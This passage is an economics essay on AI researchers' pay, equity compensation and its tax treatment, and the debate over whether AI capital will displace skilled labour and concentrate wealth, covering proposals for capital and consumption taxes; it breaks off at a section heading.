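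Pay appears to be rising below the very top. An algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that ordinary researchers now regard 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000) as the acceptable minimum, twice the figure of a year earlier. A shortage of trained people explains this rise, not the superstar effect. Pay surveys are a better guide than one researcher's account to how widespread the shortage is.

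The stars' gains are also small compared with the money flowing through the industry, so individuals can bargain extremely well while researchers as a group collect only a small share. If 200 people earned $30 million each, their pay would total $6 billion a year. According to Sanders and Schneier, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, so that pay would equal less than 2% of their spending.

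Someone who received $250 million and paid 45% of it in tax would keep about $137 million. That is nearly fourteen times the neighbour's fortune, but less than the average wealth of households in the top 0.1%.

### A race between firms

A highly paid researcher may earn more than she adds to the world. If two labs are competing for a prize worth $1 trillion, a researcher who raises one lab's chance of winning by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million to that lab. But the other lab's chance falls by the same amount, and everyone else gains only if she makes the technology arrive sooner or work better. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to be a fraction of a second faster, with almost no benefit to society.

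Sanders and Schneier go further and argue that paying for stars is a mistake even for companies that want faster scientific progress. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations had more impact, and research finding that Nobel laureates have worked in ever larger teams. This is good evidence against the idea of the lone genius but weaker evidence against the superstar effect, because a large team may still depend on one person's judgement about what to try, and the studies don't compare a team with and without its star. Larger teams may also have had more money.

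None of this lowers a researcher's pay today, but it means her pay depends on her employers' willingness to keep racing and the cash they have to do it. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's investment is about to exceed the cash its operations generate. If investors lose patience, the highest offers could shrink quickly.

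### How long the scarcity can last

Earlier skill shortages ended. According to Axios, specialists in internet networking could name their price in the 1990s, as could wireless experts in the 2000s. High pay draws people into a field, and universities start to teach knowledge that was once rare. The number of employers competing for a skill can also fall. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy investment in pre-training, a recruiter says in ChinaTechNews, so specialists in it have fewer firms bidding for them.

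Some researchers think they have limited time left to use their skills, Axios reports, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI instead predicts that as research turns into managing large numbers of AI agents, people with deep intuition and experience of running teams will become more productive, and $100 million a year may not be enough to hire them. The prediction holds only if human judgement stays better than the AI systems' own, or at least adds something to it.

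This matters less the more a researcher earns. Someone who earns $30 million in a year keeps about $16.5 million after 45% tax, and overtakes the neighbour within that year. A colleague on $1 million a year might save $400,000 in the first year and 2% more each year after that. After 40 years she would have 92% of the neighbour's wealth if he spent nothing, so she needs her skill to stay scarce for her entire career.

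## The case that pay in shares turns workers into owners

A researcher whose pay depends on a scarce skill loses that pay when the skill stops being scarce. But once her shares vest, she keeps them whatever happens to her job, and they earn the same return as anyone else's. Supporters of equity pay conclude that paying staff in shares turns them into owners. In *Human Capitalists*, the economists Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2022) give that name to employees who get a large part of their pay in shares.

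### How equity pay works

Many technology companies grant restricted stock units (RSUs), which give employees shares at no charge as the units vest, typically over four years. The main alternative is the stock option, a right to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price, usually their value on the day of the grant. An employee can use the option to buy below the market price if the shares rise, or let it lapse if they fall. An option gains proportionally more than an RSU when the share price rises, but it can easily end up worthless, while an RSU keeps some value unless the company fails.

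An employee who leaves normally forfeits any equity that hasn't vested, so equity helps a company keep people. Paying in equity also saves cash. Until American accounting rules changed in 2004, companies could leave most of the cost of options out of their reported expenses, which made profits look higher.

An employee of a listed company can usually sell her shares soon after they vest. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company can often forbid sales to outsiders. Some large start-ups hold tender offers, in which investors or the company buy employees' vested shares at a set price, often with a limit on how much each person can sell. Otherwise employees have to wait until the company lists or somebody buys it.

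Zwick (2022) explains in *Comments on “Human Capitalists”* that American tax law treats these grants differently. RSUs count as wages when they vest, valued at that day's share price. When an employee exercises a non-qualified option, the difference between the market price and the exercise price counts as wages. With an incentive stock option, she can avoid reporting any wages if she holds the shares long enough, and she pays the lower capital gains rate on the whole gain when she sells, although a separate minimum tax can apply earlier. The law limits incentive options to $100,000. Founders and early employees can also use the 83(b) election, exercising before vesting and paying tax immediately, while there is little or no gain to tax.

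### One grant, four tax results

Suppose a start-up grants an engineer options on 20,000 shares at an exercise price of $5, the value of a share that day. Exercising at once would gain her nothing, but the options have value because the shares may rise. If an investor would pay $2 for each option, the company has paid her $40,000. After four years the options vest and the shares are worth $20 each. She exercises the options, paying $100,000 for shares worth $400,000. Two years later she sells them at $30 each, for $600,000, and her total gain is $500,000.

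Of that gain, $40,000 is pay for her work. The other $460,000 is a return on an asset, since an investor who had bought the same options for $40,000 would have made that profit. One could also count part of the rise in price before vesting as pay for staying, since she had to stay four years to collect. The tax system divides the money differently, and the division depends on the form of the grant. The last row of the table assumes that she received 8,000 RSUs instead, also worth $40,000 at the start and vesting after four years.

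| Form of the grant | Taxed as wages | Taxed as capital gain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-qualified options | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Incentive stock options | $0 | $500,000 |
| Options exercised on the first day, with an 83(b) election | $0 | $500,000 |
| RSUs | $160,000 | $80,000 |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, largely follows the tax records. It counts the $300,000 from the non-qualified options as wages in the year she exercises them, and counts nothing from the incentive options. International guidelines recommend counting an option's value when the company grants it, $40,000 in this case, but the BEA lacks the data to do so.

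If a company gives an employee options in place of $40,000 of salary, its output doesn't change, but in the year of the grant its recorded pay is $40,000 lower and its recorded profit $40,000 higher. Part of what the employee earned by working therefore appears in the accounts as income from capital. If enough companies do this, labour's measured share of income falls even when workers receive as much as before.

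### What *Human Capitalists* measured

Eisfeldt and colleagues tried to measure how much pay the usual statistics leave out. American listed companies have to disclose how many shares they have reserved for employees, because issuing those shares will dilute other shareholders' holdings. They collected these figures for 5,271 companies in 133 manufacturing industries from 1960 to 2019, copying the later years by hand from company filings.

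Reserved shares are a stock, and pay is a flow. In detailed data for 1996–2005, a reserved share waited an average of 5.69 years before the company granted it to somebody. The study rounds this up to six and calculates

equity pay in a year = (reserved shares × share price) / 6

A company with 60 million reserved shares at $10 each would therefore have paid out $100 million in equity that year. The study adjusts these amounts for the sales of private firms and foreign plants, and adds them to wages from a census survey that excludes equity. It assigns all equity pay to "high-skilled" workers, meaning everyone outside production, including clerks as well as engineers. Tax data support this assumption reasonably well, since 97% of equity pay goes to the top tenth of earners. About 78% goes to employees below the top executives.

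The table shows the results as percentages of value added, which is the value of manufacturers' output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy. The last row gives equity as a percentage of high-skilled pay.

| US manufacturing, average per decade | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-skilled workers' wages | 17% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Equity pay | 1% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
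| High-skilled workers' total pay | 18% | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| All workers' wages | 38% | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| All workers' total pay | 39% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Equity as a part of high-skilled pay | 7% | 18% | 33% | 36% |

Labour's share of manufacturing income fell by 16 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s if only wages are counted, and by 11 points if equity pay is included. Including equity therefore removes about a third of the overall decline, and 87% of the decline for high-skilled workers. Most of the remaining decline was a loss to production workers, whose wages fell from about 21% of value added to 11%.

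The study also asks whether companies gave equity on top of wages or in place of them. Its method uses the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input to production can take the place of another. Above 1 the two are substitutes, and cheaper machines reduce the workers' share of income. Below 1 they are complements, and cheaper machines raise it. On wages alone, skilled workers and machines come out as mild substitutes, at 1.09. The more equity pay one counts as ordinary reward for work, the lower this estimate falls. A separate comparison between industries gives 0.66, and the two estimates agree if 98% of equity pay replaced wages. (For production workers and machines the elasticity is 1.28.)

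The method is indirect, and the 98% figure depends on the study's model of production being right. But the conclusion is plausible, because high-skilled workers' total share hardly moved while equity's part in it grew fivefold. The finding also weakens the case for equity pay as a route to wealth. If companies mostly replaced cash with shares of equal value, employees didn't get more pay, and any advantage has to come from the shares' later returns.

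### Why the estimates run from 36% to 45%

Earlier versions of the study gave larger numbers. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Human Capitalists* (2019), equity makes up almost 45% of high-skilled pay, and counting it removes over 60% of the fall in the labour share. A later draft by Eisfeldt and colleagues, with the same headline figures, used data on reserved shares that ended in 2005 and divided those shares by five years instead of six. It also subtracted a fifth of equity pay from wages to avoid counting exercised options twice. The final version drops this subtraction because the census wage figures turned out not to include any equity.

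Two of these changes are enough to explain the lower percentage. Suppose high-skilled pay is 100, with 45 in equity and 55 in wages. Undoing the subtraction raises wages to 64, and dividing by six lowers equity to 37.5. Equity is then 37% of the total.

The 40% figure comes from the May 2021 version of the paper by Eisfeldt and colleagues, which already used the six-year divisor and data to 2019. It gives the figure as "almost 40%" and reports the same 32% and 87% reductions as the final version, so the difference between 40% and 36% may be little more than rounding.

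The drop from over 60% to 32% is partly due to the different periods covered. Equity pay stayed at 6% of value added in the 2010s while wages kept falling, so it offsets less of the decline than it did a decade earlier. But under the final method, equity pay offsets only about 38% of the fall between the 1980s and the 2000s, so changes in method must account for most of the difference. Some numbers in the final version are still inconsistent. For example, the text puts equity pay in manufacturing at over $136 billion a year in the latest decade, while a table puts it at $116 billion.

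### How much pay the official figures miss

The size of the correction depends on what the official figures already contain. Eisfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. If equity grants grow by 12% a year, two thirds of them are non-qualified, and employees exercise those after five years, then this year's official wages include only

2/3 × e^(−0.12 × 5) ≈ 37%

of the value of this year's grants. The study also cites tax data in which gains on non-qualified options averaged $55 billion a year across the whole economy in 2008–2017, compared with its own estimate of $100 billion of equity pay in manufacturing alone.

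Both comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. The first leaves out any rise in the share price between grant and exercise, which can be very large. In the engineer's case, official wages include $300,000 for a grant worth $40,000. The second leaves out RSUs, which Zwick notes also appear on tax forms as wages. The 2021 version cites an estimate that restricted stock had become about half of equity pay, so much of equity pay does reach the official figures.

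The study's formula may also overvalue options, since it prices every reserved share in full. It would value the engineer's grant at $100,000 instead of $40,000. A standard option-pricing formula gave somewhat lower values than the study's when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared the two for 1996–2005. They attribute the gap mainly to companies understating what their options were worth, and partly to the standard formula leaving out restricted stock. Pricing shares in full is probably a third reason, though it matters less as companies replace options with RSUs.

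When the study corrects the BEA's manufacturing figures, which already include some equity pay, the fall in the labour share shrinks by 20% instead of 32%. Economists who study the labour share often use BEA data, so 20% is the better guide to how much their results would change, though it applies only to manufacturing.

Two comments appeared in the same volume as the study. Violante (2022), who wrote one of them, also co-wrote the 2000 paper on skilled workers and machines from which the study takes its model. Zwick, who wrote the other, is enthusiastic and suspects that the study, if anything, understates the missing pay. He cites a 2019 survey which found that about 90% of Silicon Valley companies grant options, and that 80% of those use incentive options, which never show up as wages. Only 20% of listed companies use incentive options.

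Zwick also tests the result by calculating how much of corporate profits would have to go to employees to explain the fall in their share of value added. In 2017 American corporations produced $11.09 trillion of value added and paid employees $6.42 trillion, or 57.9%. Returning to the 62.9% of the early 1980s would have taken another $556 billion, about 34% of corporate profits. Employees own far less of the corporate sector than that, but explaining a third of the fall takes only 11% of profits, close to the 10% of listed manufacturers' shares that *Human Capitalists* estimates employees own.

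The match is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because the 10% comes from the same reserved shares. That figure includes shares companies have set aside but not yet granted, and it excludes shares employees have already received and kept. Profits that go to employees as shareholders are also capital income, so counting them as missing pay blurs the distinction the study was meant to draw.

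Zwick and his co-author Zidar now make a broader version of this argument. They attribute a substantial part of the fall in labour's share of income to changes in how people are paid, through both equity and the profits of owner-managed businesses, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income*.

### From shares to wealth

Shares in a listed company are worth no more to an employee than a cash bonus of the same size, because she could use the cash to buy the same shares or invest in a fund. An employee of a private company gets shares she usually couldn't buy otherwise, and they can return far more than a fund if the company grows quickly.

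Workers can catch up with owners of capital if their savings earn a higher return. The engineer who saves $100,000 a year at 5% has about 15% of her neighbour's wealth after 30 years. If she put her savings into her employer's shares and these returned 15% a year after inflation, while he still earned 5%, she would overtake him in the thirtieth year. Very few companies do that well for so long, and she would have to pick one of them when she took the job. A single grant of options can work faster but requires even more luck. For the 20,000 options to bring in $10 million before tax, the share price would have to rise about a hundredfold, from $5 to $505.

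Employees who hold company stock often have much of their wealth in it. Among Americans who don't own a business, Zwick finds that company stock makes up 40–60% of holders' share portfolios outside pensions and 20–40% of their non-housing wealth. If the company fails, they can lose their job and much of their savings in the same month, as many employees of the energy company Enron did in 2001. An heir with a diversified portfolio doesn't run this risk. Marginal Revolution suggests that income inequality may be rising partly because skilled people are increasingly exposed to risk, so similar people end up with very different results depending on where they worked.

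Options in a private company can be hard to exercise even when the shares have risen in value. Suppose the engineer leaves after four years, when her shares are worth $20 each. Companies commonly give departing employees about three months to exercise their options. Exercising hers costs $100,000, and if the options are non-qualified, she also owes $135,000 in tax on her $300,000 gain, assuming a 45% rate. In that case she needs $235,000 in cash for shares she may not be able to sell for years, and she loses the options if she can't raise it.

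People who join later get much less from a grant of the same value. A colleague who arrives when the shares are at $20 might also receive $40,000 of options, but at $8 each she gets only 5,000, with an exercise price of $20. If the shares reach $30, she gains $50,000, a tenth of what the first engineer made. If they fall to $15 instead, she gains nothing, while the first engineer is still $200,000 ahead. By the time a company is famous enough for many people to want its shares, the price of a new grant already reflects most of that success.

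Most workers never face these problems, because they receive no shares. *Equity Pay Beyond the C-Suite* (Nielsen, 2024) reports that 84% of American listed companies paid some of their employees in equity in 2019, but the amounts varied widely between companies. Zwick finds that more than half of the top 1% of earners who don't own a business hold stock in their employer, and that few people in the bottom 90% do. Employees' share of listed manufacturers has also stopped growing, and fell from 12% in the 2000s to 10% in the 2010s. Manufacturing lost many jobs in the years when its skilled staff were becoming shareholders. Zwick, discussing the study at a conference, said there are "no human capitalists at shuttered plants", and equity pay did nothing for the workers who lost their jobs.

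## The case that AI capital will replace skilled labour, and the replies

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that AI may eventually leave engineers and researchers in the position of factory workers whose plants closed. Trammell is an economics postdoc at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, according to Forethought, which interviewed him. He and Patel think Piketty was wrong that wealth has always tended to outgrow wages, but that AI will probably make it do so in future. Once machines can do all the work that production needs, they say, nearly all income will go to the people who own the machines.

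### From complements to substitutes

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises capital's share of income. Below 1, they are gross complements, and that share falls as capital accumulates.

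Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have been gross complements so far. Besides statistical estimates, they point to what inventors work on. Suppose an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots, with each robot as productive as a worker. Making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on robots. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. Growth in the most advanced economies has also been roughly steady for a long time, which is further evidence. If capital could already do without labour, it could reproduce itself, each better technology would speed up its reproduction, and growth would have kept accelerating.

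Rognlie (2016) also rejects Piketty's account of the past. He finds that it needs an implausibly high elasticity, and that the size of the capital stock and capital's share of income don't move together as it requires. Scarce and expensive housing, which doesn't replace workers, fits the recent rise in capital's share better.

Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 when robots can build, run and repair other robots, because adding capital will then no longer require adding workers. They call this full automation, which they define as machines being able to produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital being abundant. This definition is weaker than the name suggests, since people could still have jobs.

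### Ten times as much capital

A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows how much the elasticity matters. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a is the weight of capital. In a competitive market, workers and owners each receive what their last unit adds to output, and capital's share of income is

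aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

If a is one third and there is one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1 and capital's share is one third, whatever the elasticity. If capital then grows to 10 units, the change in its share depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and K^ρ is 0.1, so capital's term in the formula is 0.033 and labour's is 0.667. Capital's share falls to about 5%. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 3.16, so capital's term is 1.05 and its share rises to about 61%.

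| Elasticity | Output | Capital's share | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +43% | 5% | +104% | −98% |
| 1 | +115% | 33% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | +196% | 61% | +72% | −46% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | +300% | 83% | no change | no change |

At an elasticity of 2, the wage rises 72% even though labour's share drops from 67% to 39%, because output nearly triples. With 1,000 times as much capital, labour's share would be only 6%, but the wage would be eleven times its starting level. Trammell and Patel accept that wages can rise while labour's share falls, and added a note in January 2026 that wages might be very high under full automation. They are concerned instead about inequality. In the example with 1,000 times as much capital, the total income of capital owners rises about 350-fold.

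### How wages could fall

Wages never fall in the table because only the number of machines changes, and it only increases. AI also lets machines do new kinds of work, which the formula can represent as a larger weight a. If a rises from one third to two thirds while capital and labour stay at one unit each, output stays the same and the wage halves. At an elasticity of 2, capital would have to grow more than sixfold to bring the wage back to its original level. Workers therefore lose if machines take over tasks quickly and the extra capital arrives slowly.

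*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model. Output per worker rises with automation in every case. In the main version, AI complements labour enough for the wage to rise too, but by less than output per worker, so labour's share of income falls. If AI capital is a perfect substitute for labour, the wage falls.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out an extreme case. (He is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Computing power can do every kind of work at some finite cost, and it keeps getting more abundant. Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, meaning work the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy or doing science. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. A worker who competes with machines then adds only as much to output as the computing power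 she saves, so

wage = A × computing power needed to do her hardest task

where A is the output from one unit of computing power. A settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share goes to zero. Supplementary work pays even less than this formula gives, since otherwise firms would automate it too.

The engineer from the earlier examples earns $350,000 because nothing else can do the hardest parts of her job. If $80,000 of computing a year could do her whole job, no employer would pay her much more than that. Whether her pay drops suddenly depends on what holds automation back. If software is the obstacle and computing power is plentiful, the extra pay she earns because her skills are scarce disappears as soon as AI learns her last task. If computing power is the obstacle, firms automate that task only after her wage has reached the cost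 of the computing, so her pay doesn't drop suddenly.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't lose in his model. Suppose some of them set up a zone without AI and produced as everyone did before. They would make as much as they used to earn. In an efficient economy, moving them there can't raise output, so they must already be earning at least that much outside. The proof assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone would have to compete with data centres for them, and wages could fall. The result also applies only to total wages, so some skills can lose a great deal while others gain.

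*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that while AI is replacing one group of workers, each 1% improvement in AI raises the pay of workers who complement it by more than 1% relative to the pay of those it replaces. This relative increase is 2% if the complementary workers have a weight of one half in the AI technology. Some AI researchers could be among the workers who complement AI, and many software engineers could be among those it replaces.

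### Who would end up with the capital

If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income went to capital, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the coefficient for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further because poorer households own homes rather than shares, and a cheap house in Kansas City isn't useful for making chips or robots.

Small differences between owners would then compound. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one saves 90% of her capital income while the other saves 80%. At a 10% return, the first is 2.5 times as rich as the second after a century. At a 50% return, roughly what self-reproducing machines might earn, she is 33 times as rich. Rising wages and falling returns limit this divergence today, but they would no longer do so under full automation.

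Owners would also differ in what they can buy. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make investing talent irrelevant, but they think large investors will keep better access to private companies. Outsiders struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, so small investors will pay less for its shares than large investors who can examine the technology. And if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little by listing its shares for everyone else. AI might instead widen small investors' access by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

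Private companies also help some people catch up today. New firms take customers from old ones, and part of the gain goes to founders and early employees who didn't start out rich, so fortunes shift from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel argue that this would end under full automation, because the entrepreneurs would themselves be capital, which owners could pass on to their children. Workers could then no longer become owners through equity pay.

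The remaining ways to end up rich are to start rich, save a lot and take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel judge risk by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, someone offered repeated even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of her wealth each time. If people save equally and have the same investments available, those who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. Stopping one's heirs from spending the money, for instance through a trust, also helps. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who isn't already very rich to take unusually large risks, though they expect most who do so to go bust.

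Suppose AI ended the engineer's wages after ten years. If she had saved $100,000 a year at 5%, she would have about $2.1 million, including her original $500,000 and its growth. Her neighbour would have $16.3 million if he spent nothing. Her wealth would be 13% of his, and that share would shrink as she spent her returns. If automation raised returns to 15%, she would receive about $310,000 a year, almost as much as her old pay, and he would receive $2.4 million.

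Long before it is complete, automation could make wealth less equal. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on a 2022 model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation affects wealth through a gap in returns, a generalised form of Piketty's r − g. Random differences in how fast fortunes grow then determine inequality at the top, as in Piketty's simulations.

### Work that machines may never take over

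Some economists expect labour to remain the bottleneck, in which case AI would make it more valuable. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as weak links in production. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3. Even if most tasks could be done in unlimited quantities, the remaining tasks would still limit total output.

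Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If AI did everything software does in infinite quantities, total output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Cognitive work might account for a third of the economy. If AI did all of it in infinite quantities, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. The price of the automated work would collapse, and most of the gain would go to whoever did the remaining tasks.

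This model's long-run results depend on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks stay out of reach, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If the fraction done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share settles near 37%. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, full automation produces explosive growth before 2060.

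*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) confirms that a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is not enough to protect labour. If capital becomes productive enough at every task, its share of income goes to 100% whether tasks are complements or substitutes. When they are complements, this happens because machines spread to new tasks faster than the tasks they already do get cheaper. Past estimates of the elasticity are therefore less decisive than either side suggests. Whether there is some essential task that machines remain unable to do matters more.

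*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests that physical work may be what remains for people. If computing power is limited, people keep some of this work if automating it costs enough. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal, but not writing software. A software engineer could benefit from rising pay for such work only by changing jobs, and many others would be trying to do the same.

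AI researchers might do better. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If the need for that judgement continues to limit research, the people who have it will earn more as the other inputs get cheaper.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks that demand for human work will survive even if machines can do everything. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, while people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had imagined. He also expects people to prefer art, company and entertainment from other people because they come from people. If envy persists in a world of plenty, as Trammell and Patel assume when they worry about inequality, then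 the desire for human company should persist too. (Thompson adds that he encourages his daughter to pursue art, and is also building up capital for her.)

The history of farming is weak evidence here, because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. Buyers' preference for human providers is a better argument. If everyone, including the owners of robots, always spent 20% of their income on things that only people could provide, labour's share of income could not fall far below 20%. Trammell and Patel's case requires buyers to accept machine-made versions readily enough that spending doesn't shift to human work as machine output gets cheaper. Nobody knows whether buyers will. Even if Thompson is right, the money might go to few people, because his main example, podcasting, meets Rosen's conditions for the superstar effect.

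### Whether capital can grow without limit

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 and that capital's share would then rise, but he denies that it must approach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep growing relative to labour forever. People will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. If the return falls to that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60% or 80%.

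In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below a third of its starting value. Suppose the return starts at 12% a year, depreciation is 5% and savers require 4%. Savers stop adding capital when the return falls to 9%, which just covers depreciation and the return they require. By then there is about 2.6 times as much capital as at the start, capital's share of income is 44%, and the wage is 20% higher. For capital to grow forever, the starting return would have to exceed 27%.

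Albrecht thinks AI makes the requirement harder to meet, because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require 3%, the return must stay above 33%. In the example, the starting return would have to be 99%, which means a machine would earn back its price in about a year.

This part of his argument is less convincing. AI hardware loses value mainly because newer hardware does more for the same money. If the price of computing falls 30% a year, a dollar buys 43% more of it next year, and a given amount of computing has to earn less and less to justify its cost. That makes endless accumulation easier. If progress stops, hardware also stops becoming obsolete. Albrecht is still right that a high elasticity alone does not take labour's share to zero. Trammell and Patel's argument requires machines to keep earning high returns however many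 there are, and shortages of land, energy or materials could prevent this.

### Whether the owners would be human

Another objection, from Thompson, is that the essay assumes AI will transform everything except property law. He finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey human owners under the rules of 2025. If AI did produce abundance, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

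The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), lists the argument's assumptions: humans survive and keep control, they own most of the capital, they make sensible investment decisions although AI is far smarter than they are, and everyone respects property claims of unlimited size. He says extreme inequality follows from these assumptions by basic mathematics, but he doubts that such a world could last. The AI systems that invest best will end up with most of the property if they are allowed to own it, and it is hard to see how AI systems could run an economy if they aren't. Either way, he thinks the distribution of wealth among humans is probably not the main problem.

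This is a serious objection to any plan to survive automation by owning shares, because a share is worth only what a company and a legal system will honour. It matters much less for the next decade or two, while people still run the companies and the courts. An engineer deciding whether to keep her shares also can't do much about it.

Zvi also disputes that inequality would be bad in itself. He would happily be a thousand times richer and free from ageing even if somebody else owned a galaxy. He worries about great fortunes because they buy power. Thompson similarly argues that if machines can supply everything people want, it may not matter who owns them. But this requires the owners to share, because people without wages, transfers or capital of their own can't buy even very cheap goods.

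### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with rates that rise steeply with a person's wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, because people generally care less about what their heirs will have than about what they can spend themselves. Around half of what people leave is money they would have used had they lived longer, so taxing it does less to discourage saving. Taxing land and other natural resources would do less harm, but these earn only about 5% of world income, too little for such a tax to limit inequality.

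The tax has to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so he puts all his returns into the other. At a 5% return, it takes about eight years for the second country to have twice as much of his capital as the first. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Factories that need no workers could also go almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries pressuring it. Trammell and Patel admit that agreement would be harder to reach than it is now. Zvi thinks the major powers could enforce such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, but doubts that voters would still control those powers once nobody needed the voters' work or military service.

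Even a global tax would slow growth, because people can avoid it by saving less. Albrecht argues that workers would bear the cost. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 20% tax means capital must earn 5% before tax. Firms then use less capital, each worker produces less, and wages fall. In the standard model, wages fall by slightly more than the tax raises, so workers would lose even if the government gave them all the revenue.

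This argument is strong while people still live mainly from wages and capital accumulates only until its return falls to the minimum that savers accept. It doesn't apply to the world that Trammell and Patel describe. If machines earn 20% after depreciation however many there are, and savers require 4%, a 50% tax leaves owners with 10%. That is still more than they require, so they go on accumulating, though more slowly, and the tax falls on them. Trammell and Patel concede that the slower growth would be a larger loss than it is today.

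The main alternative is a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend it as the main source of revenue once AI has displaced much human labour. A constant 25% tax on spending reduces what every dollar can buy by a fifth, whether it was earned or inherited and whether it is spent now or in thirty years. It therefore taxes existing fortunes without penalising saving. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax would be efficient if the revenue were paid out equally to everyone. But wealth, and the power that comes with it, would continue to concentrate. The rich might also postpone spending until a later government lowered the rate.

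Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, meaning returns above what investors needed to make an investment. If investors would have funded an AI company for an expected 10% a year and receive 40%, taxing the other 30 points would not have deterred them. But most such investments fail, so part of a high return may just be compensation for risk. Korinek and Lockwood make a tax on AI capital the main instrument only in a later stage, when AI systems absorb a large part of the economy's output for their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital each year.

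None of these taxes would necessarily protect jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision to automate. If replacing staff raises profit from $10 million to $12 million, a 30% tax leaves the firm with $7 million if it keeps them and $8.4 million if it replaces them, so it still replaces them. To change the decision, a charge would have to apply to each task the firm automates. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI specifically becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), taxing chips and robots has different effects from taxing AI software.

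Korinek and Lockwood prefer spreading ownership of capital in the years before AI displaces much labour. A government could buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, or give every citizen a stake directly. People who never worked at a frontier lab would then own some of the capital that may replace them, without governments having to tax the normal return on investment.

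## How large the pay premium for AI work is and who receives it

As long as machines can't do their work, people who build AI systems earn more than most workers with similar education and experience. Estimates of this premium range from about 5% to 62%, mainly because they compare different groups of workers. Top AI researchers in industry earn about $1.5 million a year more than their counterparts in universities.

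Part of the pay premium for AI work may be a reward for skill, which other engineers can expect to get if they learn machine learning. Part may come from the employer, because companies that do AI work are often rich and pay everybody well. An engineer gets this part only if one of those companies hires her. Part may also come from selection, if the people who go into AI would have earned more in any field. An engineer doesn't gain this part by moving into AI.

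### Census pay records

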